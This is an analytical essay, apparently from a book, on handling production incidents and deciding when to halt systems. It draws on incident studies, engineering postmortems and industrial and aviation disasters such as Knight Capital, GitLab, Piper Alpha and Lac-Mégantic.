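*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues at Microsoft, examines how engineers resolved severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, the company's meeting and messaging service. Satarin (2023) gives the study's design and figures in a set of slides with the same title. The researchers read the records of 152 incidents that had complete postmortems, and sorted each by its root cause and by what restored the service.

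Faulty code caused 27.0 per cent of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.9 per cent by correcting code. Faulty configuration caused 12.5 per cent, and engineers ended 13.2 per cent by correcting configuration. Nearly 80 per cent of the incidents therefore ended without either fix. Among the incidents caused by faulty configuration, 47 per cent ended with a rollback and 21 per cent with a corrected configuration.

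Chen and colleagues used similar categories for Microsoft services that host generative AI models, with data from June 2020 to February 2024. They counted severe incidents too, but Microsoft didn't let them publish the number. The shares in the two studies were as follows.

| What ended the incident | Teams, per cent (Ghosh and colleagues) | Generative AI services, per cent (Chen and colleagues) |
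|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| Change to infrastructure, such as adding machines or moving traffic | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| Action by an outside party | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| Corrected configuration | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Improvised measure | 11.8 | 22.4 |
| Corrected code | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9 | 19.7 |

In both studies, engineers corrected code in fewer than one incident in twelve. The shares of the other categories vary more. For a comparison group of Microsoft's other cloud services, Chen and colleagues put improvised measures at 54.7 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for Teams. Either Teams is unusual or the two groups of researchers defined "improvised" differently.

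Microsoft has also published two versions of the best-known figure, 80 per cent. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, applies it only to incidents caused by faulty code or configuration. Satarin's slides apply it to all 152 incidents, and his arithmetic supports this, since 100 less 13.2 and 7.9 is 78.9. If he is right, the figure is less striking, because most of the incidents were not caused by faulty code or configuration and so would not be expected to need a fix to either.

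Engineers may also know the cause of a failure when they mitigate it without fixing it. If they add machines to an overloaded service, they have left the code alone but understood the problem. Sillito and Kutomi provide the best evidence that engineers do not simply restore service first and understand the failure later. They analysed 30 incidents in detail, half from interviews with eight engineers and half from published reports. In all but one, the mitigation seemed to address the immediate cause, and the engineers had generally investigated first. The exception was a failed installation that the responder assumed was the cause and rolled back.

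After a bad release, the engineers in the sample deployed a corrected version slightly more often than they rolled back. In one case, engineers left a suspicious change in place because they couldn't see how it would cause the fault, and regretted it after hours of studying the computer's memory. Rolling it back would have both ended the incident and pointed to the cause.

The sample doesn't show how common any of this is. Engineers told the researchers about memorable incidents, some of them years old, and companies seldom publish reports about dull ones, such as a rollback that ends the trouble in five minutes. The Teams figures come from one company's files rather than from memory or published reports, but the researchers had to drop about 35 per cent of the incidents because their postmortems were missing or incomplete.

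Ghosh and colleagues also found that correcting code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than rolling back. Some of the gap may exist because incidents that allow a rollback are easier to handle, since there is a recent change and someone has spotted it. It is more telling that in 30 per cent of the incidents, mitigation was late even after engineers had identified the root cause, because instructions were poor or they had to carry out steps by hand. A prepared tool might have helped those users where a better diagnosis would not.

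### Telling people while the service is down

Engineers under the mitigate-first rule can tell users about a failure while they are still repairing it. In the Kubernetes Engine outage, users heard about the problem 18 minutes after Zara declared the incident and more than two and a half hours before anyone had a plausible cause. In Newson's incident, a member of the support team took over external communication less than seven minutes after he declared it.

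Google makes this possible by dividing the work between an operations lead and a communications lead, with an incident commander over both. It borrowed the scheme from the Incident Command System, which American firefighters devised in 1968 for wildfires. The person who declares the incident usually becomes commander and holds every role they haven't handed to someone else. One person can fill all the roles in a small incident. Crume and colleagues consider informing users as important as the technical work, because consistent, suitably detailed updates build trust. They want users to hear what is affected, how bad the problem is, what workarounds may exist and when it may end.

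Declaring an incident early brings in people who may know the answer. Lexmond learned this when half the machines in one data-centre zone went down. He took it for a power failure, but each time he followed the written procedure, the zone failed again. He declared an incident after about an hour. Hours later, the group realised that the machines were crashing under load as they came back, which shifted their work onto other machines.

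One of the system's original designers, who had moved to another team, finally joined the call. He made every machine report itself as healthy so that traffic would spread evenly, and recovery began within minutes. He had needed about 45 minutes in an incident that lasted eight hours. Lexmond thinks calling him in the first two hours would probably have shortened the incident, though he can't know.

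He also spent much of those eight hours telling newcomers what the group had already tried. Keeping a written record during the incident reduces the need for this. At PagerDuty, a company that makes software for alerting engineers, a scribe writes down each action, who owns it and when it happened, as people join and leave the call. Notes also help engineers undo their own experiments. An engineer who changes four settings in an hour and remembers only three can't undo the fourth, which adds a new fault to the original one.

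An early notice doesn't need to give a cause, and one that does can be wrong. During the Bluesky outage, the status page attributed the failure to another company's service, because Calabro had seen data going missing on the way from a cloud provider. The missing data turned out to be unrelated, and he apologised. The notice would have been safe if it had said only that the site was failing and engineers were working on it.

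European law also staggers its reporting deadlines. The NIS2 directive, which the EU adopted in 2022, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure. Once they become aware of a significant incident, they have 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report, due one month after that notification, must include the likely root cause.

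The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. A 2025 delegated regulation normally requires them to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. These notices go to regulators, so they don't replace a message to users, and 24 hours would be a very long time for people who can't reach their money to wait for news.

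The full explanation comes afterwards, in the postmortem. The postmortem for the Kubernetes Engine outage listed 28 follow-up tasks, and the one for Newson's small incident listed nine. Without this step, the mitigate-first rule would leave faults in place to cause the same incidents again.

### When engineers stop the releases

Site reliability engineers also sometimes halt new releases while keeping the service running. Whether they do depends on the error budget, the amount of failure a service may have before it misses its reliability target. If the online shop aims to handle 99.9 per cent of requests correctly over four weeks, its budget is the remaining 0.1 per cent. With steady traffic, a complete outage of about 40 minutes would use it up.

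When one payment in twenty fails, the shop uses up its error budget at a twentieth of the rate of a complete outage. Two hours of these failures use as much of the budget as six minutes of complete outage, and ten minutes use as much as half a minute. A quick rollback therefore protects the budget as well as customers.

While error budget remains, the team may keep releasing new features and accept that a few will cause trouble. Under the example policy in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, a team that has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks halts all changes and releases, except for the most urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. Most incidents begin with a change, so the halt removes the main source of new ones and gives engineers time to work on reliability.

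This resembles the andon cord in that people stop the process that produces faults until it is fit to continue. But a Toyota worker pulls the cord over a single clip, while the error budget allows many faults before anything stops. Engineers can also stop one release over one fault, as an on-call developer at Google did with new software for Google Home speakers when he saw a strange pattern in its traffic. In either case the halt does users little harm because the version they already have keeps working, though they wait longer for new features and sometimes for an improvement that would have made the service more reliable.

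An error budget makes sense only for failures that a service can tolerate in small numbers, such as a failed payment that the customer can retry. An article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, argues that Google's products now also face losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and permanent data loss, for which the budget is zero. Rapid mitigation is not enough for these losses, because a rollback can stop medical records from leaking but can't undo the exposure of those already read.

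## When halting is safe and when it does harm

Freezing new releases is easy, and stopping Toyota's line is nearly as easy, since a half-built car can stand still for an hour without hurting anyone. Both halts lead straight to a safe state. Some systems have no safe state, and others reach one only if people stop them in the right order or keep tending them afterward.

The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, sorts stops into types by how much they require of people and equipment. Three of his types come from escalators, process plants such as oil refineries, and railways.

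### An escalator, a refinery and a train

Anyone may press the red emergency button on an escalator. The danger is usually easy to see, and people can still use a stopped escalator as a staircase. But an abrupt stop can throw riders forward, so for ordinary halts operators may use a "glide stop", which brings the steps to rest over about a metre and a half. The emergency button stops the steps at once, because freeing a person whose clothes have caught in them is worth the risk that somebody falls.

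A prank doesn't justify the risk of stopping an escalator. In London, people who stop one without an emergency can be fined. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs for the buttons in 1989, after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

A refinery or chemical plant has to be shut down in steps. Suppose a reactor holds a mixture that gives off heat as it reacts, and a pump cools the reactor by circulating cold water around it. Cutting the power to the whole unit stops the pump but not the reaction. The mixture gets hotter and reacts faster, and the pressure rises until something vents or bursts. The operators have to shut off the supply of ingredients first and keep the pump running until the reactor has cooled.

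Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Engineers work out the order in advance, without time pressure, and fit sensors and valves that bring the plant to a safe state if a measurement passes its limit. Relief valves and physical containment are backups if these fail. Engineers also commonly design the plant so that a loss of power or signal moves it towards the safe state. In the United States, even a court order that closes a dangerous workplace can't keep out the people needed to shut it down safely.

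Stopping a train is fairly simple, but another train may be coming up behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the rear guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. On the way he clipped detonators, small explosive charges, to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If he saw no further signal, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

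Modern crews can clip a wire across the two rails instead. The signalling system then treats that stretch of track as occupied and sets the signals protecting it to danger.

Passengers have an alarm too, but on current trains it applies the brakes only at a platform. If somebody pulls it between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. A platform is a safer place to get off than a tunnel, even though a passenger in a smoky carriage may want to stop immediately.

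This arrangement depends on passengers knowing that someone has heard them. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, noticed little or no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track. Ten years later, at Clapham Common, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves off a train in similar circumstances. The alarm worked both times, but unlike a Toyota worker who pulls the cord, the passengers had little sign that help was coming.

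### A halt that came undone

A safe state can also become unsafe over time. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a driver parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes in Quebec, just over seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure.

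Later that night, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. Perez recounts that with no engine supplying the air brakes, their pressure slowly leaked away. Just before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town about a quarter of an hour later, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

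The firefighters sensibly shut down the burning engine, but it was helping to hold the train in place. The parked train had looked safe for hours, and it would have stayed safe if the driver had set enough hand brakes, which need neither power nor attention. A useful test of any safe state is whether it would last if the power failed and everyone left. Canada's transport regulator later barred railways from leaving locomotives unattended on main track when they were coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

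### Flying the aircraft first

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, its order took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in flight to continue to their next planned landing.

Landing is the nearest thing a pilot has to a halt, but the runway may be out of reach. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* gives the example of a small plane whose engine fails 300 feet above the ground, just after take-off. The pilot takes four seconds to react, then turns back towards the runway at 3 degrees a second. Because the turn carries the plane well to one side, it has to turn 225 degrees to point at the runway again, which takes 75 seconds. Gliding down at about 1,000 feet a minute, the plane would need 1,316 feet of height to last the full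 79 seconds. The handbook usually favours landing more or less straight ahead, even on poor ground, because the pilot then arrives slowly and under control.

A pilot with a failing engine can land more easily before it quits, while there is still time to choose a field and enough power to correct mistakes. The FAA calls this a precautionary landing. It warns that too many of these situations become forced landings because of wishful thinking, and by then the engine has quit and the pilot can no longer choose a field.

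Pilots learn from their earliest training to aviate, navigate and communicate, in that order. They first control the plane's attitude (the angle at which it flies), speed and height, then work out where it is and where it is going, and only then talk to air traffic control. In *Fly the Aircraft First* (2015), a safety leaflet for pilots, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts that they may answer controllers and passengers late, or not at all, if answering would put control of the aircraft at risk.

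Both the stop-the-line rule and the mitigate-first rule begin with a signal, so this order looks like an exception. It makes sense because a pilot has little attention to spare and the danger is immediate. In a fact sheet on distraction, the FAA (2022) calls conversation a powerful distracter and says that head-down tasks greatly reduce a pilot's ability to monitor the aircraft. A plane that nobody is flying may hit the ground within a minute or two. The air traffic controller can move other traffic out of the way or suggest a heading, but can't fly the plane.

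Pulling an andon cord, by contrast, takes about a second and brings someone who can do the job. Whether to signal first therefore depends on how much attention the signal takes and what the listener could do in time. The pilots' order still allows for a prompt call, and the same leaflet advises pilots who think they might be in an emergency to declare one. On an airliner, one pilot can talk while the other flies.

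The FAA illustrates its advice with Eastern Airlines Flight 401. In December 1972, its crew became absorbed in a faulty indicator light for the nose wheel, and none of the four professional aviators in the cockpit was watching the altitude. The plane descended into the Everglades near Miami, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

The regulator acknowledges that other factors contributed but considers the failure to fly the aircraft the most critical. The crew were studying a fault while a more urgent danger grew, so the crash supports controlling the aircraft before diagnosing a fault. It is weaker evidence for putting communication last, since radio calls hadn't distracted them.

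### Piper Alpha and the halt that came late

People also fail to halt when halting would be safe. Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. At about ten in the evening on 6 July 1988, leaking condensate, a liquid made mainly of propane, exploded on board. The disaster killed 167 men, including two rescuers.

Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* retells the events from Lord Cullen's public inquiry. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. An emergency valve on Piper Alpha's oil line apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the neighbours flowed backwards onto the burning platform. The oil fed a large pool of fire around the gas pipelines, and the first of these burst at about 10:20. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40, and Claymore at about 11:00.

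An earlier halt would have helped only if it had stopped the right flow. Macleod and Richardson think shutting down the gas sooner would almost certainly not have averted the disaster, because the other platforms couldn't have emptied the pipelines in time. They think shutting the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. They also consider Piper Alpha doomed once the first gas line had burst, which left the other platforms about twenty minutes to act. Tartan took about forty minutes and Claymore about an hour.

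Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to the loss of communications, which failed with the first explosions. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* instead attributes it to crews who could see the platform burning but didn't feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore. This second account deserves some caution because it is a summary on a website about human error, and Macleod and Richardson don't repeat its claim.

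The two explanations fit together, because a dead radio matters most to people who are waiting for permission. But the first calls for a tougher radio, and the second for a standing instruction to stop pumping when a neighbouring platform is on fire and nobody answers. The crews could have followed such an instruction with the equipment they had, but the practice on the North Sea platforms was apparently to carry on if they heard nothing. Ninety years earlier, the Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule that told drivers to treat the absence of a signal as danger.

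Waiting for instructions also led to deaths on Piper Alpha itself. At least 81 men were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it slid into the sea. According to Hansard (1990), the energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen thought the death toll there might have been significantly lower if someone had told the men to get out however they could.

### Authority, means and reluctance

If the crews on Tartan and Claymore did feel unable to stop without permission, they lacked authority, which employers and regulators can grant in advance. American federal rules leave the emergency shutdown of a hazardous plant to qualified operators. Other workers who see the danger may only refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, which protects them but doesn't shut down the plant.

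After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a process hazard, and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Such a recommendation is rather like the first pull of an andon cord, because it goes to someone nearby who knows how to stop the unit safely.

The authority to halt is of little use if the equipment for halting doesn't work. Anyone who tried to isolate Piper Alpha's oil line had to rely on a valve that apparently leaked. For years, the platform had also kept its fire pumps on manual start most of the time so that they wouldn't suck in divers working below. During the fire, men tried to reach the pumps, but smoke and flames drove them back. Protecting the divers was reasonable, but other platforms did so by switching the pumps to manual only while divers were near the inlets.

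A death on an escalator in 2026 is harder to classify. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, most on the staircase alongside. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

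The marked button worked, and everyone who passed had the authority to press it. Some may have been reluctant to get involved, though Perez notes that such inaction is rare, citing research on public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. The two who pulled at McCluskey were evidently willing to act, but it may not have occurred to them that they could stop the machine, in which case the button was of little use to them.

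Later events give this reading some support. The transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. This is only one case, and people may have learned more from news of the death than from the campaign.

Airline pilots are a clearer example of reluctance to halt. An approach to landing is unstable if, for instance, the plane is too fast or too high as it nears the runway. The pilot is then required to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. The pilot stops the landing but keeps flying because a plane is safer in the air than on a bad approach. Yet pilots go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis that Perez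 cites.

These pilots have the authority and the means to break off the approach, and they are instructed to do so. But a go-around uses fuel and time, the runway is in sight, and most landings after an unstable approach presumably end well. Each safe landing makes the rule seem less necessary. The rule may indeed be too strict, since the figure doesn't show how dangerous the other 97 per cent were. Either way, giving pilots permission to stop won't change their behaviour, because they already have it. The industry has turned to automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

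Before any of these obstacles arises, people can fail to recognise the danger. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, alarms for high pressure sounded in the early hours of 15 November 2014. The operators attributed them to a familiar problem, liquid collecting in the vent pipes, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The operators thought they were dealing with an old plumbing problem, so reluctance to stop played no part. Liker and Meier's advice to make a process stable before installing andon cords applies here too, because people who hear the same alarm every week for a harmless reason will assume the same reason when the danger is real.

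### Conditions that favour a halt

Stopping is worthwhile only if continuing would add to the harm. A moving escalator, for instance, keeps tightening a caught shirt. An office that has posted one letter to the wrong address gains nothing by closing its postroom, unless the address list is faulty and more letters are about to go out. The halt must also cut off whatever sustains the harm, such as the oil that fed the fire at Piper Alpha.

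The system must be able to reach the safe state from where it is now. A plane with a failed engine may be too low to turn back to an airport directly behind it. If a plant needs an hour to cool, its operators have to begin an hour before they need it cold, so they have to act on weaker evidence than they would like. Anyone the stop endangers, such as the driver of the next train, needs a timely warning.

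How much evidence to demand before stopping depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a needless stop costs a factory £1,000, and failing to stop for a real danger costs £50,000. If a stop would prevent the whole loss, stopping saves money on average whenever the chance of real danger is above one in fifty. The case for stopping is stronger when people can easily restart the system but can't undo the harm, as with a death or a poisoned river, and weaker when other people depend on the system every minute, since the stop harms them.

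The harm from a halt can also change as the halt goes on. Suppose a waterworks draws from a river, and a sensor suggests that something toxic is drifting downstream. The works has a day's supply of clean water in its tanks. The operator should close the intake even on a doubtful reading, because this keeps the poison out of the pipes and customers will still have water that day. If the river is still bad when the tanks run low, homes and hospitals will start to go without water, so the operator has a day to find another supply.

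## When repairing first makes matters worse

Under the mitigate-first rule, engineers act before they know the cause, so some of their repairs will be wrong. A wrong repair usually wastes a few minutes, but sometimes it damages working parts of the system, eases the symptoms while the fault spreads, or destroys evidence that would have revealed the cause.

### A rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

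The orders came from a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them out for trading. It ran on eight servers. Its code still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. If anything switched the function on again, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

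In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace the old function and reused that function's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched the function on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. On that server, the flag still started the old function.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth began buying and selling without limit. Senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old function in place, so flagged orders triggered it on those servers too.

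The team reasonably suspected the new code, since the trouble began on its first day of use. Hochstein and his colleagues undo recent changes on the same kind of evidence. But this rollback didn't return the system to a state known to work, because nobody knew how the old code would treat the new orders. The flag's meaning had changed since the old function last ran. The team undid only half of the change, because it removed the new code while flagged orders kept arriving.

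The SEC does not say when the removal happened, so it is unclear how much of the loss it caused. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the unwanted orders whatever their source. Some customers' orders would have gone unfilled for a while, which harms a broker, but Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute that the router kept trading. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight also had no automatic limit that would have disconnected the system for them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders.

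Knight had also missed an early signal. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, much as nobody watched the inbox that received the hospital safety reports.

The SEC thinks a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server. A second person might also have questioned the removal by asking what the old code would do with the new flag. But with the router still trading, a five-minute discussion would have cost about $50 million. The team needed to disconnect the router first, and could then have taken as long as they liked to check the repair.

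### The wrong database at GitLab

In January 2017, GitLab.com, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, kept its database on two servers. The primary handled all database requests, and the secondary held a continuously updated copy, ready to take over if the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer trying to repair the secondary deleted data from the primary.

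At about 11 p.m., after hours of heavy load, the secondary fell too far behind to catch up. The repair is to delete the secondary's data and copy everything again from the primary. An engineer deleted the data and started the copying program, which seemed to hang. The team raised a limit on the primary's connections, but the database would not restart. They lowered a different limit to get it running and tried the copy again, but the program still showed no sign of doing anything.

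The program was behaving normally. It waits silently until the primary starts to send data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made this clear. The engineer who later explained this behavior wasn't there that night.

At about 11:30, one engineer guessed that the earlier attempts had left stray files on the secondary and tried to delete them, but ran the command on the primary instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

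The team could not restore the data from the secondary because they had emptied it as part of the repair. The daily backups turned out not to exist. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing, and the receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting the failures. The best remaining copy was one an engineer had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying it back took around 18 hours because it was on slow disks. GitLab lost everything that had entered the database after that copy was made, by its estimate at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 new user accounts. The code itself survived because the site stores it separately.

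The team probably had more time than it felt it had. Users had suffered from the heavy load that evening, but the secondary was only a spare, and its failure alone didn't keep anyone from using the site. The risk of running without a spare would have grown with each hour, but the team could still have taken a minute or two to ask a colleague to confirm which server the command would run on.

The engineer could also have made the step reversible by renaming the data folder instead of deleting it. Renaming is just as quick and keeps the data until the repair has worked, but the disk needs room for two copies.

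After the outage, GitLab put most of its effort into making recovery easier rather than keeping engineers from running dangerous commands. A safer delete command would protect the data from that one mistake but not from a failing disk. The recovery work included hourly copies of the database, automatic tests of whether backups can be restored, and an owner responsible for the safety of the data. GitLab also planned to change the command prompt to show engineers more clearly which server they are on. Most of this work is done when nothing is wrong, so it is easy to put off. Before the outage, nobody at GitLab had been responsible for testing the backups.

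### How much risk a repair may carry

In 2016 a bug in YouTube's caching system disrupted videos around the world for about fifteen minutes. Engineers tried a risky way of shedding load. It didn't end the outage, and it set off a cascading failure, in which each part that fails pushes its work onto others until they fail too. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes the incident briefly and doesn't explain how the cascade began. The incident is awkward for the mitigate-first rule because Google's troubleshooting chapter recommends dropping traffic to prevent cascades.

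Walcer and colleagues conclude that engineers should risk more on a mitigation only when the outage is more severe. Suppose the engineers at the online shop, which handles 1,200 payments an hour, have an untested way to shed load. Four times out of five it ends the trouble at once, but otherwise it takes the whole shop down for an hour. A careful repair would also take an hour.

If one payment in twenty is failing, the shop loses 60 payments while it waits for the careful repair. The untested measure has a one-in-five chance of losing all 1,200 payments, so the shop would lose 240 on average by using it. If every payment is failing, the shop loses 1,200 by waiting and still only 240 on average with the untested measure. The measure is therefore reckless while most payments are going through but sensible once none are. Walcer and colleagues likewise accept that engineers may decide to bypass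 standard procedures when everything is broken.

The hard part is knowing that the measure fails one time in five. Drills like those Mace recommends would give engineers some idea of the failure rate and also make the measure less likely to fail. Without drills, engineers have to guess, and a tired engineer who wants the errors to stop may guess too low.

Before starting a repair, engineers should also know how to stop it. Walcer and colleagues recommend that every risky action have a "big red button", a simple way to reverse it or shut down whatever it has started. One Google engineer narrowly avoided causing a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before the change sent from it could spread. That worked, but it is better to plan such a step in advance.

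Sometimes engineers can remove the danger by changing the order of the repair steps. In 2015 lightning struck the power grid near a Google data centre in Belgium four times within two minutes, and many disks briefly lost power. Each machine attached to those disks needed a restart. But some of the machines were also running customers' programs that the power failure hadn't affected, and a restart would have shut those down.

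According to Google, engineers first restarted the machines that held no customer programs. Before restarting the others, they moved the unaffected programs to different machines. They had no procedure for this and had to write new tools during the incident. Meanwhile, some customers had trouble reading and saving their data. This order protected unaffected customers but made the affected ones wait longer, which is probably the right choice when the wait is short and an abrupt restart would interrupt people's work.

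### Google Home and the fault that came back

In 2017, a developer found a real fault in new software for Google Home, a speaker that responds to spoken commands, and halted the release. His team then spent almost two weeks relieving the fault's symptoms. At 11:48 a.m. on Monday 22 May, Jasper, the developer on call, noticed that speakers were fetching the files they use to recognise their owners' voices every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the rollout of the new version, which had reached 25 per cent of users.

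A colleague linked the extra traffic to a known bug that the team planned to fix after this release. The team asked for a higher quota, the limit on how many such requests Google's servers would accept, and resumed the release. The bug did add some traffic, but it wasn't why the speakers were fetching their files so often.

By Wednesday 31 May, the new version had reached half of users. That morning, customers began to report that their speakers answered every command with an error message. The team asked for another quota increase, and by Thursday the complaints had stopped. The release continued, although nobody had found the root cause.

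The new version reached everyone on Saturday 3 June, when few developers were available, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. On Sunday the team asked for a third increase. A manager raised the quota at 3:33 p.m., and the errors stopped. Soon afterwards, the team found the root cause, a bug in the new version that made speakers fetch the files about 50 times too often.

Each increase was large enough only for the number of speakers that had the new version at the time. If a speaker with the new version makes 50 times as many fetches as one without it, total fetches are about 13 times normal when a quarter of speakers have it, about 25 times when half do, and 50 times when all do, so a quota that was enough on Thursday could easily be too small by Saturday.

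Google's reviewers count three occasions on which mitigation stopped the harm. They don't object to raising the quota, since customers needed their speakers to work, but they say the team should have postponed the release after the first increase until it had fully determined the root cause. A careful team leader at Toyota would treat a bad clip in much the same way, replacing the one in the door and taking the rest of the box away from the line.

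Keeping the release halted would have done little harm. Three-quarters of users still had the old version, which worked, and they would only have waited longer for the release's other changes. The higher quota would have been enough for the remaining quarter.

Deciding when to end the halt is harder. Jasper's team resumed the release partly because it believed it already knew the cause. It could have tested that belief by checking whether the known bug was big enough to make each speaker fetch its files 48 times a day, as Jasper had seen. Google acknowledges in its troubleshooting chapter that engineers can often find only probable causes in a live system, because reproducing a fault on purpose may be impossible or cause more downtime. Requiring certainty before every release would delay some of them for months.

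A team with only a probable cause could resume the release for a small share of users and closely watch the original symptom. For Google Home, that meant counting how often the speakers fetched their files. The quota determined whether users saw errors but didn't affect the number of fetches, so a team that watched only the errors would think the fault was gone.

A mitigation can also help engineers find the cause if somebody watches its effects. On the Sunday, engineers moved traffic away from a group of machines with a high error rate, and the errors moved with it to other groups. This suggested that the cause was the quota rather than faulty machines. Google's reviewers think the team would have found the cause sooner if it had declared an incident at the start, because the speaker and server developers had misunderstood each other for days.

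### Repairs that erase the evidence

Restarting a crashed server often gets it working again but also clears its memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong. An ordinary fault will probably recur, giving engineers another chance to study it. They can also take a faulty machine out of service without restarting it and examine it while other machines do its work.

A break-in is different because an intruder may not leave the same traces again. Without those traces, the victims may not learn how the intruder got in, which passwords they have, or which other machines are affected. The standard fix for a compromised computer is to reimage it, which means wiping it and reinstalling everything. Wiping erases the traces, so investigators would first like to save the logs, the memory contents, and a disk image, which is an exact copy of the disk.

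The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory with the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, advises responders to collect logs and other data before mitigating, without alerting the intruder. Mitigating too early can lose the contents of the memory. It can also warn intruders, who may hide their tracks or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware, which makes the victim's files unusable until the victim pays.

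The five authorities also list "Only fixing the symptoms, not the root cause" among the common mistakes. If responders block one internet address the intruder is using but don't find out how the hostile software got in, the intruder can switch to another address and stay. The block makes the network look clean, just as the higher quota made the speakers look healthy.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more flexible. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025) says responders have to balance the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. NIST is wary of deliberate delay, as when an organisation redirects an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment, to watch what the intruder does. It warns that the intruder could gain more access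 or compromise other systems in the meantime, and it wants responders to consult their legal department first.

Whether to save evidence or contain the intruder first depends on what the intruder is doing. If ransomware is locking one server after another, more files are lost with each minute responders spend copying evidence, so they should disconnect the machines immediately. If someone has been quietly reading a company's email for three months, another hour will probably do little more harm, and the evidence may reveal what the intruder has read.

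Responders can often stop an intruder from using a machine to reach others, while preserving its memory, by disconnecting it from the network and leaving it switched on. Similarly, NIST suggests that organisations consider having security software automatically move a compromised machine to an isolated network. The intruder may well notice, which is the five authorities' concern, so this is a poor choice when responders still don't know how many other machines are affected.

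Saving an image of a one-terabyte disk at 100 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours. A company with a spare machine can restore the service there and copy the old disk later, but without a spare it has to keep its users waiting or give up the image. NIST doesn't expect formal evidence handling after every incident, since most malware incidents won't lead to a prosecution. It advises organisations to consider whether a prosecution is possible, along with the cost of storing the data and of keeping the equipment needed to read it.

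Logs are much easier to protect if the organisation prepares in advance. NIST recommends constantly transferring them from other machines to a small number of log servers. Responders can then wipe a compromised machine without losing the logs it has already sent. The five authorities recommend keeping logs for at least a year.

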